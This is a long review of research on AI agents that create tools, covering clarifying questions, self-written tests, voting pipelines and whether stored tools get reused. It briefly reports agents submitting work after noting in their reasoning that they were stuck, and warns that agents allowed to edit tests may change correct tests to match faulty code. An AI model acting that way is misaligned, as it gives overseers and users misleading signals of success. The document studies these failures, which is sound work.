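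The tools were useful even before these fixes. The whole library had to be generated only once, which took about 800,000 tokens. In production, using the tools instead of writing new code for each alarm cut the median response time by 42%. On 1,500 historical alarms, the agent's error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. Without tools, the agent sometimes checked a similar but wrong metric, or reached the right conclusion and then reported it incorrectly.

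### Learning undocumented behaviour by trial

Amazon's data-collecting agent had a written procedure to follow. In *OpaqueToolsBench*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could learn what undocumented tools do by using them. The tools already existed, but an agent building a new tool on an undocumented service has much the same problem.

In the first of three settings, the researchers took simple functions, such as one that computes the area of a polygon, replaced their names with meaningless ones and deleted their documentation. In their method, ToolObserver, an agent attempts a task, then an editor model writes documentation based on the calls and results. The agent tries again with the new documentation, and the process repeats until the editor makes no more changes or reaches a limit. The editor isn't given the correct answer. With GPT-5, the process took 3.4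 rounds on average.

GPT-5 completed 80% of the tasks this way, compared with 44% using Play2Prompt, an earlier method that tries out each tool separately on made-up requests and that used 7.5 times as many tokens. In another version of the test, the agents could read what each function did but had no information about its arguments. At first they completed no tasks, because they kept calling the functions with no arguments. With ToolObserver they completed 86%, compared with 95% when they had complete documentation.

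The other two settings were harder. In one, an agent played chess by choosing one of several engines to make each move, without knowing that each engine specialized in one phase of the game. GPT-5 chose the best engine 23.5% of the time at first, 40.1% with the documentation it had learned and 64.4% with accurate documentation. When the engines differed only in overall strength, learning raised the figure from 24.9% to 29.1%, while accurate documentation raised it to 100%. In the third setting, the agent had to find obscure facts with search tools that covered different collections. With one set of these tools, learning raised GPT-5's accuracy from 21.8% to 22.1%, while accurate documentation raised it to 27.8%.

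These gains were smaller even though the editor could see the correct answers or game results during training. This is probably because a bad function call often produces an error that identifies the problem, while a weak chess engine still returns a legal move and the wrong search tool still returns documents. It is hard to tell from a single result like these whether another tool would have been better. An agent writing a lodging tool could learn the correct date format from one error message, but might need many searches to discover that a site lists sponsored places first.

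### How often agents notice a gap

An agent can learn from live data how a system behaves, but not which averaging window the writer of a procedure had in mind. To find that out, it has to notice that the information is missing and then ask. The closest controlled studies concern agents that fix or write ordinary software, and in nearly all of them a language model plays the user.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, removing important details. Each agent received either a full report or a shortened one and could question a simulated user who had the full text. A neutral prompt told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, while a stronger one told it that asking was critical to success.

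| Model | Neutral prompt: gaps missed | Neutral prompt: needless questions | Strong prompt: gaps missed | Strong prompt: needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

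"Gaps missed" is the share of shortened reports about which the agent asked nothing, and "needless questions" is the share of full reports about which it asked something. Only Sonnet 4 did well on both measures with the stronger prompt. Llama asked about almost every report, Qwen never asked, and DeepSeek asked less when the prompt urged it to ask more. The researchers counted only questions from the first three turns, so an agent that discovered a gap later would appear to have missed it.

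Newer models still ask too few questions. HumanEvalComm, an early benchmark, tests whether models respond to flawed programming problems with questions, but it doesn't record exactly what is missing from each problem. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) records the one to three necessary details, 1.65 on average, that were deleted from each of its 419 programming problems. GPT-5 asked an average of 0.70 questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29. Turning on Sonnet's extended reasoning lowered its average to 0.24. The best model tested without extended reasoning found both gaps in only 8% of the problems that had two.

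How often these models asked about a gap depended heavily on the kind of gap. Three of them asked about two-thirds of the missing units, but none asked about more than one in eight of the missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie. For example, the requirement for a lodging tool that sorts by price is unlikely to specify which of two equally expensive places comes first. These rates are rough because some categories contained few examples.

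Some gaps become visible only after work has begun. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five necessary details in each of 300 tasks, half of them database queries and half changes to existing software. An agent could ask questions at any time but got an answer only if the question concerned a hidden detail. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

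| Model and task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps found | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
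| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The fall in solved tasks is partly due to the study's design. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without help, and an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed. The share of gaps found is a better guide to how agents perform in ordinary work.

The study also links asking questions to investigation. When Opus could read a database task but couldn't look at the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. A model needs to see that there are seven rating columns before it can ask which one the user means.

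Agents don't always ask a question when they notice a gap, either. In 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues classified as alignment failures, Opus wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

### What asking gains

How much an agent loses by not asking depends on what else it can consult. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed details from SWE-bench reports and did not let the agent ask questions. The agent still solved 23.7% of the problems, down from 43.8%, probably because it could work out some of the missing details from the existing code.

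An agent that builds something new has less to consult. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and some files. It could question a simulated client before it wrote the software, and a second model checked the client's answers for mistakes. The software passed only if it met every tested requirement.

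| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Questions before and during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions before coding closed 62% of the gap for Luna and 52% for Flash. The 6% score understates how well guessing worked, because each task had about five requirements and missing any one of them failed the whole task. Luna met 37.5% of the individual requirements without asking anything and 82.7% when it could ask before coding.

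Part of the gain may also come from learning which interface the tests required. The tests call each program in a fixed way, and agents had instructions to ask about inputs, outputs and how to start the program. An agent that couldn't ask might have written working software that the tests couldn't use, much like a Tool-Genesis server whose argument names differ from the reference. For a real client with existing systems, though, those details would be requirements too.

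Stronger models did better when they could ask before coding. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. All nine models tested stopped asking early. On average, they got complete answers about only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, although they could infer some of the others from the files.

Surprisingly, Luna and Flash did much worse when they could keep asking questions while they coded. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new answers. This result is compatible with the finding that agents notice more gaps once they start work, because the agents in *SWE-Clar* could inspect the files before and between their early questions. Both results fit an approach of investigating first, asking next and writing the code last. Neither Luna nor Flash is among the strongest models, so a better agent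 might handle late answers well.

An agent can also understand an answer and still write code that contradicts it. In one task, Luna correctly explained that malformed data should cause an error, while an empty history should give an empty result. But its program first converted every input to a list, so an empty dictionary, which is malformed input, became a valid empty list and produced an empty result instead of an error.

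### What asking costs the user

The most direct burden of asking is the number of questions. When *Ambig-SWE* required agents to ask, Sonnet 4 asked 4.0 questions per problem and Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0, but they obtained about the same amount of information. Sonnet searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there, while Qwen asked immediately. With the answers, Sonnet reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. Its average number of steps rose from 65 to 75, so asking didn't save it any work.

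In *HiL-Bench*, only between a quarter and a little over half of each model's questions concerned one of the hidden details. The rest counted as irrelevant. Some of them may have been reasonable questions about something else, but a user would still have had to read and answer them.

Users also can't answer everything. *Asking What Matters* compared questions that the full problem report could answer with questions that it couldn't. The answerable ones tended to be about things a user can observe, such as an error message. Few users would know the internal state of a program's cache manager, though asking about it might be useful to the agent. Asking more questions often didn't improve the results further and sometimes made them worse, perhaps because irrelevant answers distracted the agent.

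The same researchers trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to ask useful and answerable questions. An agent that used its questions solved 36.8% of the problems, about the same as with questions from GPT-5. The small model asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

Real users may be less helpful than simulated ones, who usually have the full answer and unlimited patience. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, made their simulated users more varied by basing them on records of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Across 341 tasks, conversations with expert users were short and productive, while those with vague users were longer and yielded little. Some users changed their requirements late in the conversation. Models that asked better questions didn't always write better requirement documents, so combining the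 answers seems to be a separate skill.

None of these studies measured how long real people spent answering or how many questions they would tolerate. Li and colleagues report costs from $0.10 per task for GLM-5.3 Flash to $11.03 for Claude Fable 5.1, but these cover only the coding agent's use of its model.

An agent can ask fewer questions by first checking whether the answers matter. The method in *CONTRA* (2026) writes programs based on different possible answers to a question, runs them, and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. On problems from *ClarifyCodeBench*, it selected questions more accurately than the comparison methods for all four agents tested. In the lodging example, the agent should ask about the currency because a program that treats "under 900" as pounds would return different places from one that treats it as dollars. The agent can decide for itself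 whether to call an argument `location` or `city`, since the name doesn't affect which places the program returns.

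## Checking a new tool without trusted tests

An agent that builds a tool from a requirement usually has no labelled cases like Amazon's, and it never sees the hidden tests that benchmarks use for scoring. It therefore has to produce its own evidence that the tool works. If the agent misread the requirement when it wrote the code, it may misread it the same way when it writes a test or judges a result.

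### A tool and a test with the same mistake

Suppose a user wants a place to stay "for four nights, with a budget of 900 pounds". The agent takes 900 as the limit for each night and writes a filter and a test:

```python
def within_budget(listing, max_price):
    return listing["price_per_night"] <= max_price

def test_within_budget():
    cheap = {"price_per_night": 300, "nights": 4}
    dear = {"price_per_night": 950, "nights": 4}
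    assert within_budget(cheap, max_price=900)
    assert not within_budget(dear, max_price=900)
```

Each `assert` line makes the test fail unless its condition holds. Both conditions hold, so the test passes, but the "cheap" place costs £1,200 for the stay and the tool should have rejected it. Ten more tests like this one would pass too. The test would have caught a slip, such as `>=` in place of `<=`, because the agent is unlikely to make the same slip in both the tool and the test, but it is much more likely to repeat a misreading.

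*Coding Triangle* (2025) reports that models' solutions to programming problems passed up to 40% more often on the models' own test cases than on the real ones. When a model chose only the inputs and a correct solution supplied the expected outputs, the difference was at most 5%. This suggests that the models chose reasonable inputs but expected the wrong outputs. The models' solutions still failed some of their own tests, so the tests weren't useless.

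An agent has several other checks available, and most of them could miss the mistake in the budget filter:

| Check | What it catches best | Would it reject the budget filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Start the server and validate the schema | Crashes, missing libraries, malformed definitions | No |
| Judge whether a sample result looks plausible | Empty or absurd results | Only if the judge works out the total price |
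| Run self-written tests | Slips in the code | No |
| Write several candidates and take a vote | Mistakes that only a few candidates make | Only if most candidates read 900 as the total |
| Have a second model review the code | Code that contradicts the requirement | Only if the reviewer reads the budget correctly |
| Test general properties and boundaries | Inputs that the author forgot | Only if a property concerns the total price |

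### How reliable self-written tests are

In *DeCon* (2025), about 62% of the assertions that older models wrote for short Python problems were wrong or didn't compile. Newer models do much better on small functions. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 228 test cases from short descriptions, and only three had the wrong expected result. Larger programs are harder to test. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), only 56% of model-written tests for whole classes and 59% of those for single methods passed when run.

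When a test the agent wrote fails, the fault may be in the tool or in the test. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) points out that discarding failing tests is risky because some may have found real bugs. Letting the agent edit both the code and the tests is also risky, since it can change a correct test to match faulty code. Haeri and Ghelichi built a loop of this kind with GPT-5.3-codex, and it produced correct functions 72% of the time, the same as a simpler loop that left the tests unchanged.

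Models also write worse tests when they have already seen the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written and asked the models to test them. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code in the same conversation.

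Tests that models wrote from the description detected more faults than tests they wrote after seeing the code, even though they often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently. Coverage doesn't explain the difference, because both kinds of test ran nearly every line of code. The likely reason is that models that have seen the code tend to copy its wrong output into the test as the expected answer. Asking models to reason step by step or to check their tests afterwards didn't close the gap.

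These detection rates are probably lower than in ordinary use, because Konstantinou and colleagues left out the easiest faults. The advantage of hiding the code remained when they made the descriptions vaguer; on one set of problems, it was 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points. An agent can get this advantage with little extra work by writing its tests before the code, or by having a fresh session write them from the requirement.

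Tests for tools that query a live service often use a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared data. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely to add mocks than developers working without agents, and warns that such tests may be poor at checking real interactions. In the lodging example, the agent may have guessed the field name `price_per_night`. If it puts the same name in the mock, the test passes even if the field has a different name in the real service. A call to the live service would reveal the error.

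### Rules that a short request leaves out

Haeri and Ghelichi also measured how much a tester needs to know about the intended behaviour. For each of eight small functions, they wrote a one-line request and a fuller specification of about five rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 drafts from the short requests, and 30 failed a hidden set of tests. Sonnet 4.6 then tested the drafts without seeing them. It wrote as many tests as there were rules, except in the row with twice as many tests and the row with random inputs.

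| What the tester received | Faulty drafts caught, of 30 |
|---|---|
| The short request | 0 |
| The short request, with twice as many tests to write | 3 |
| The short request, and an instruction to list the expected behaviours first | 2 |
| The short request, and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The short request, and an instruction to check general properties on random inputs | 28 |
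| The full specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The full specification as rules, with one test for each | 30 |

One of the functions, `clamp(x, lo, hi)`, forces a number into a range. The request didn't say what should happen if the lower limit is above the upper one. The specification required an error, but the drafts returned a number. The tester told to try edge cases caught this in only two of six drafts.

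But an error is only one reasonable choice here, and the short request didn't specify it. Several of the 30 "faulty" drafts differed from the specification only on a choice the request left open. A tester without the specification could catch those only by guessing the same rule, so the table partly measures how well the model guesses.

Other faults were bugs under any interpretation of the requirements. A function meant to shorten text to a maximum length replaced the last character with an ellipsis and returned everything else when the limit was zero. A property test can find this bug without a specification by trying many inputs and checking that the result is never longer than the limit.

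A property is a condition that should hold for every input, so the tester doesn't need to know the exact answer. For a lodging search, raising the maximum price should never remove a result, and a search sorted by price should return prices in order. The faulty budget filter satisfies both properties. A more useful property is that no result's total price exceeds the budget, but an agent that thinks the budget is per night is unlikely to write it.

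Models can also invent properties. Two of the 15 sets of property tests rejected the correct Roman-numeral function because it accepted "IIII", which the specification allowed.

Full specifications don't always lead to good tests, either. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that corrected model-written tests detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the models had explicit specifications and inputs that triggered the faults. The near-perfect results in the table come from very small functions, and most of their faults were missing input checks.

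### Failures on correct code

Haeri and Ghelichi repeated the experiment with six models as testers, using the same 30 faulty drafts and the 18 correct ones. A draft counts as rejected if it fails at least one test. Without the rules, the testers had only the short request and an instruction to try edge cases.

| Tester | Without rules: faulty rejected | Without rules: correct rejected | With rules: faulty rejected | With rules: correct rejected |
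|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 89% | 93% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 56% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 77% | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 56% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Without the rules, GPT-4o-mini rejected correct drafts more often than faulty ones, so an agent could not use its failing tests to identify faulty drafts. Opus never rejected a correct draft but missed half of the faulty ones. The results also vary between runs. Sonnet caught all 30 faulty drafts here but only 18 in the first experiment, with the same drafts and the same kind of instruction. The main known difference is the service used to access the model, so the 18 is a rough figure.

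In a test-and-repair loop, a wrong test can break working code or misdirect a repair. One task called for a function that writes a duration as text and leaves out units that are zero, so one hour should be "1h". Testers without that rule expected "1h 0m 0s", and none of the functions was correct after repair. When the testers had the rule, all of the functions were correct after repair.

An agent that writes the missing rules itself can list the open choices fairly well, but it can't determine how the user would settle them. When Sonnet derived rules from the short requests, tests based on those rules caught 47% of the faulty drafts and rejected no correct ones. When the prompt asked it to focus on errors and boundaries, the tests caught every faulty draft but rejected 33% of the correct ones. For example, Sonnet's rules required the Roman-numeral function to reject lower-case letters, but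 the specification required it to accept them. Such rules may be more useful as questions for the user than as tests.

Mutation testing doesn't reveal this problem. It measures how sensitive tests are by making small deliberate changes to correct code and counting how many the tests detect. Tests written without the rules detected 95.9% of the changes, slightly more than tests written with them (93.9%). The tests that expected "1h 0m 0s" scored especially high because they failed on nearly everything, including the original code.

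### Whether writing tests improves an agent's work

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that models improved their programs significantly when they used trusted tests to repair them, but struggled on the same basic problems when they used tests they had written themselves. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), Chen, Peng and colleagues studied six models on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

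Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the problems and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2.4% and solved 71.8%. To separate the effect of testing from the quality of the model, the researchers changed the prompts to encourage or discourage new test files:

| Model and change | Problems solved, of 500 | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, encouraged | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
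| Gemini 3 Pro, encouraged | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, discouraged | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, discouraged | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in problems solved was statistically significant. The tests may still have had value, because the results for Kimi are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. The projects also came with human-written tests that the agents could still run. An agent's own tests may matter more for a new tool, which has no others.

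The content of the test files may help explain the small effect. On the problems it solved, Opus wrote an average of 20 lines that printed a value and only five assertions. A printed value helps only if the model reads it and judges correctly whether it looks right. ToolMaker accepted two wrong first drafts by relying on the same kind of judgment. Across the five models that wrote enough tests to compare, only 3.5% to 9.2% of the assertions checked for a range, an approximate value or an expected error.

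### Passing a task and meeting the contract

A tool can also complete a real task and still be wrong. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *EvolveTool-Bench*, measured this with the benchmark behind the disputed finding that 96.8% of agent-written tools got every hidden input wrong. It has nine sessions of 11 tasks. Five sessions use invented data formats, three use numerical problems and one uses a web service. Each session contains:

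- three tasks that the agent can solve with tools it already has
- two that need a new capability
- two variants that could reuse the new tool
- one that requires combining tools
- one that checks whether an earlier capability still works
- two with difficult edge cases.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy distinguish verification, which checks the answer to the task, from conformance, which checks the tool itself. The answer may depend on a single call to the tool, whereas the conformance check uses 10 to 22 inputs that cover everything the capability should handle. The researchers wrote these inputs before any agent made a tool.

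In one session, a Sonnet model wrote a decoder for an invented binary format and tests for the decoder. The decoder passed half of those tests. The session scored 0.95 for task completion, but the decoder gave no correct answers on the conformance inputs.

The 222 tools written by Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average conformance score of 0.018 out of 1, although they handled about half of the adversarial inputs without crashing. One decoder scored zero for correctness despite scoring 0.78 for code quality, which covers things like documentation, types and error handling. Even if some of the tests didn't suit the tools, scores this low are a reason not to treat a completed task as proof that a tool is ready to store.

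A failed task is not a reliable sign of a faulty tool either. About two-thirds of the calls to existing tools occurred in tasks that failed. The rate was similar for agents that had only the tools supplied at the start, so many tasks probably failed because they were hard, not because a tool was faulty.

The benchmark defines a composition rate (the share of combining tasks that succeed) and a regression rate (the share of repeat checks that fail), but Kaliyev and Maryanskyy don't publish either one separately. In the main Haiku experiment, the combining task had a reliable automatic check in only four of its eight sessions. The repeat task had one in all eight, but the published completion rates mix its results with those of the other tasks.

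Both measures are also part of a "library health" score, along with reuse, duplication, unused tools and the share of tools that pass a quality threshold. In a Sonnet experiment, two tool-making methods scored 12.0 and 15.2 points higher than an agent that made no tools. Because the score combines several measures, the gain doesn't show whether the tools worked well together or whether adding them broke anything.

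### Amazon's pipeline without labels

The most complete attempt to replace trusted tests is a variant of Amazon's pipeline that writes its own provisional labels. For each of the 44 tools, it works like this:

1. Three agents each investigate one unlabelled case in the live data and reach a verdict. The pipeline saves a trace of their work.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 discards any trace that doesn't follow the written procedure.
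3. GLM-4.7 uses the remaining traces to write ten independent candidates for the tool. The pipeline runs every candidate on the three cases.
4. The candidates and the remaining traces vote on each case, and the majority verdict becomes its provisional label.
5. A candidate that agrees with all the labels and passes a code review by a language model stays as it is. Each of the others gets a diagnosis of its disagreements and a rewrite. The pipeline then holds a new vote. This happens for five rounds.
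6. The pipeline keeps the candidate that matches the most labels. It breaks ties first by code review and then by the length of the code.

Kujanpää and colleagues scored the finished tools on the same held-out cases as before:

| Configuration | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Labelled pipeline | 94.5% |
| Label-free, as described above | 91.6% |
| Label-free, with one candidate | 83.0% |
| Label-free, without repair, without code review, or with one sampled case | 88.2% to 89.5% |
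| Label-free, with Opus 4.7 and a clarified procedure | 99.1% |

The label-free version came within three points of the labelled one, but it used Claude Opus 4.7 to diagnose disagreements, while the labelled version used GLM-4.7 throughout. The gap might be wider if both used the same models.

Having ten candidates mattered most, and simple probability shows why. Suppose that all three traces survive, so that there are 13 votes, and that each vote is independently right with probability *p*. The chance that at least seven are right is

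P(majority right) = Σ C(13, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹³⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 7 to 13

where C(13, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* votes from 13. If *p* is 0.8, the majority is right 99.3% of the time. If *p* is 0.4, because most candidates share a misreading, the majority is right only 23% of the time, and voting makes the result worse than picking one candidate at random.

Amazon's candidates aren't independent, because the same model writes them all from the same procedure and traces. Models kept making the same mistake in the tool that should return true when there are no violations. Ten candidates with that mistake would outvote a correct trace, and the repair loop would then introduce the mistake into any candidate that had avoided it. A split vote is more informative. If six versions of the lodging tool treat 900 as a total and four treat it as a nightly limit, the agent can ask the user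 which is right.

Voting is also easier for Amazon than for many tools, because every verdict is true, false or "no data". Ten lodging tools might return the same places in different formats or a different order, so a program would have to decide which results match before counting votes.

Code review helped less than voting, but removing it still lowered scores by 2.1 to 3.4 points. A reviewer can compare the code with the procedure, so it might notice a ten-minute average where the procedure specifies five minutes. Having a reviewer separate from the model that wrote the code probably helps. When Haeri and Ghelichi asked models to reread and revise their own functions without running tests, the share of correct functions fell from 38% to 25% for Haiku, rose from 38% to 50% for Sonnet, and stayed at 54% for Opus.

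Seeing the code can mislead a separate reviewer too. In a further experiment by the same researchers, a tester caught seven of the 24 faulty drafts without seeing the code, but none when it was shown the code. When given the specification's rules, it caught all 24 whether or not it saw the code.

The 99.1% result fits this pattern, because the clarified procedure gave every candidate and reviewer better information about what the tool should do. That run also used a stronger tool-maker, Opus 4.7 instead of GLM-4.7, so the rise from 91.6% can't be attributed to the clearer wording alone. In the labelled pipeline, though, clearer wording helped more than a better model did.

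## Whether agents reuse the tools they make

Suppose an agent has written its lodging search tool and stored it. Whether the work paid off depends on what happens afterwards, and there are four separate things to measure:

| Measure | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The agent created a tool | Count the tools in its library |
| The agent called the tool | Find any call in the logs, including calls in the task that prompted the tool |
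| The agent called it in a later task | Find calls in the logs of other tasks |
| The tool improved the later task | Repeat that task without the tool, using the same model and budget |

Studies of tool-making systems have mostly reported accuracy, which is relevant only to the last measure, and often without equalizing budgets. EvolveTool-Bench counts reuse, but only as one part of its "library health" score.

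### Higher accuracy without reuse

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked whether two systems with reported gains in accuracy on mathematics had reused what they stored. One was TroVE, which builds a library of Python functions as it works through a series of problems. For each problem, a model writes 15 programs, of which five ignore the library, five create a new function, and five use a stored one. TroVE has no answer key, so it picks the answer that the most programs produce.

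TroVE's logs weren't public, so the researchers reran it on MATH, a set of competition problems, and got within two points of the published accuracy. After 3,201 test questions, its libraries held 15 functions, not counting import statements. Only two of these functions appeared in later correct solutions, `is_perfect_square` in one and `is_prime` in two.

The researchers then dropped the five programs that used the library and had the model write five more of the other two kinds, so it still had 15 attempts. Accuracy rose on three of the four subjects they tested, and two of those gains were statistically significant. In number theory, it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. It fell slightly in geometry, where the library contained only import statements. TroVE's lead over simpler methods therefore probably came from voting among 15 answers.

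The other system, LEGO-Prover, writes formal proofs that a program called Isabelle can check. Its "tools" are lemmas, small proven results that a longer proof can use, and it had learned more than 20,000 of them. In the published logs of its successful attempts, 1,233 lemmas were given to the model that writes the proofs, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. The names of six lemmas appeared in two solutions, and no lemma's name appeared in three.

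In a second audit, *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) ran LEGO-Prover with newer models and distinguished using a lemma in one proof from reusing it in others. With GPT-4o mini, 47 of 189 successful proofs contained the name of a retrieved lemma, and 13 contained a whole lemma, so the model could use what it retrieved. But only one lemma's name appeared in two proofs, and that was in a faulty step that LEGO-Prover's automatic corrections replaced.

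LEGO-Prover's developers had suggested that lemmas might still help as examples to adapt. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measured what share of a lemma's text would have to change for it to fit inside a proof. Lemmas that the model had retrieved fitted a proof better than lemmas it hadn't, as one would expect if the model adapted them. But retrieved lemmas were no better than the others at fitting two different proofs. Most lemmas seem to have been too specific to help with a second problem.

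The gain in accuracy came from extra computation. LEGO-Prover writes and revises lemmas in parallel with the proofs, so each attempt cost about six times as much as an attempt by Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that asks the model for the proof directly. With o3-mini it cost 14 times as much. Earlier comparisons gave both methods the same number of attempts. These are the shares of problems solved when the researchers also held the cost equal:

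| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether agents reuse their tools. It can rise because a system samples more answers, takes a majority vote, retries failed steps or uses more compute on each problem, and systems built around a library often do several of these too. A strong model can also solve a problem without using a cluttered or useless library, and a weak model may not benefit even from an excellent one.

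The audits don't show that models are incapable of reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the MATH problems are too varied for reuse, and that standard Python libraries already cover what the problems have in common. SymPy, for instance, can test whether a number is prime, so a stored `is_prime` function adds nothing.

### Reuse in office work

Office tasks offer more chances for reuse because many involve the same chat service or file store. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (September 2026), Mak, Suresh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 a shell, which is a command line that can run any program, and a folder whose contents were kept between tasks. The prompt encouraged the agents to save reusable tools in the folder and call them later. For comparison, the same models also did the tasks with only the shell.

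The study used two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany has 174 tasks in a simulated software company, and APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

| Benchmark and model | Tools made | Called | Called in a later task | Score, shell only → with saved tools | Tokens per task, shell only → with saved tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 21 | 19 | 12 | 69.4% → 67.1% | 264,000 → 249,000 |
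| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 67.1% → 66.4% | 377,000 → 436,000 |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 32 | 29 | 14 | 48.5% → 46.9% | 215,000 → 237,000 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 44.6% → 45.9% | 176,000 → 228,000 |

Both models reused their tools. The most popular tool, a script that extracts text from documents, was used 254 times. The counts may understate reuse, because the logs can miss tools that an agent deleted, and a tool made near the end of the sequence had few later tasks in which it could be reused.

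But reuse didn't raise scores. Averaged over both models, the change was −1.6 points on TheAgentCompany and −0.2 on APEX-Agents, and neither is distinguishable from zero. The upper limits of the confidence intervals are +0.3 and +2.0 points, respectively. The results are similar for only the tasks in which an agent called a saved tool, with average changes of −0.6 and +0.1 points.

GPT-5.5 used all ten of its APEX-Agents tools in later tasks, but calls to reused tools succeeded less often (80.1%) than code it wrote on the spot (86.2%). Argument errors accounted for most of the gap. The model may have recalled its own tools' interfaces incorrectly, but Mak and colleagues don't establish the cause.

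Scores also didn't improve when the researchers added ready-made tools to the shell, including 60 they had built for TheAgentCompany (−0.6 and −0.2 points). This suggests that the agents' own tools didn't fail to help because they were poorly written. A model that can write a working script in a few lines has little to gain from a saved one, whoever wrote it. Amazon's tools did help its agent, which would otherwise have had to work out the same checks again for every alarm.

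### Skills that agents write for themselves

Several larger studies have tested skills that agents wrote. Their results apply only partly to tools, because skills are mostly instructions. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a sample of about 767,000 public skills, 60% consisted of a single file. About 52% of all the files were Markdown text and 7% were Python.

SkillsBench has 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity, each with human-written skills. For a separate test of self-written skills, one session of an agent read the task and wrote a skill for it, under instructions not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with that skill. These are the pass rates:

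| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Skills that agents wrote themselves lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while human-written skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. To find out why, Li and colleagues read a small number of runs with large differences. In 10 of 12 runs by Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill. This makes the size of the drop hard to explain, because a skill can't mislead an agent that hasn't read it. Either the skills lowered the pass rate a lot in other runs, or something else about the setup lowered it.

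With Claude Code, both sessions shared one sandbox and one trial, so writing the skill could take up the whole trial. In a task that required converting a 3D model, the agent had already produced a correct file in a temporary folder during the first session. It followed the instruction not to solve the task, and the trial ended while it was still writing the skill.

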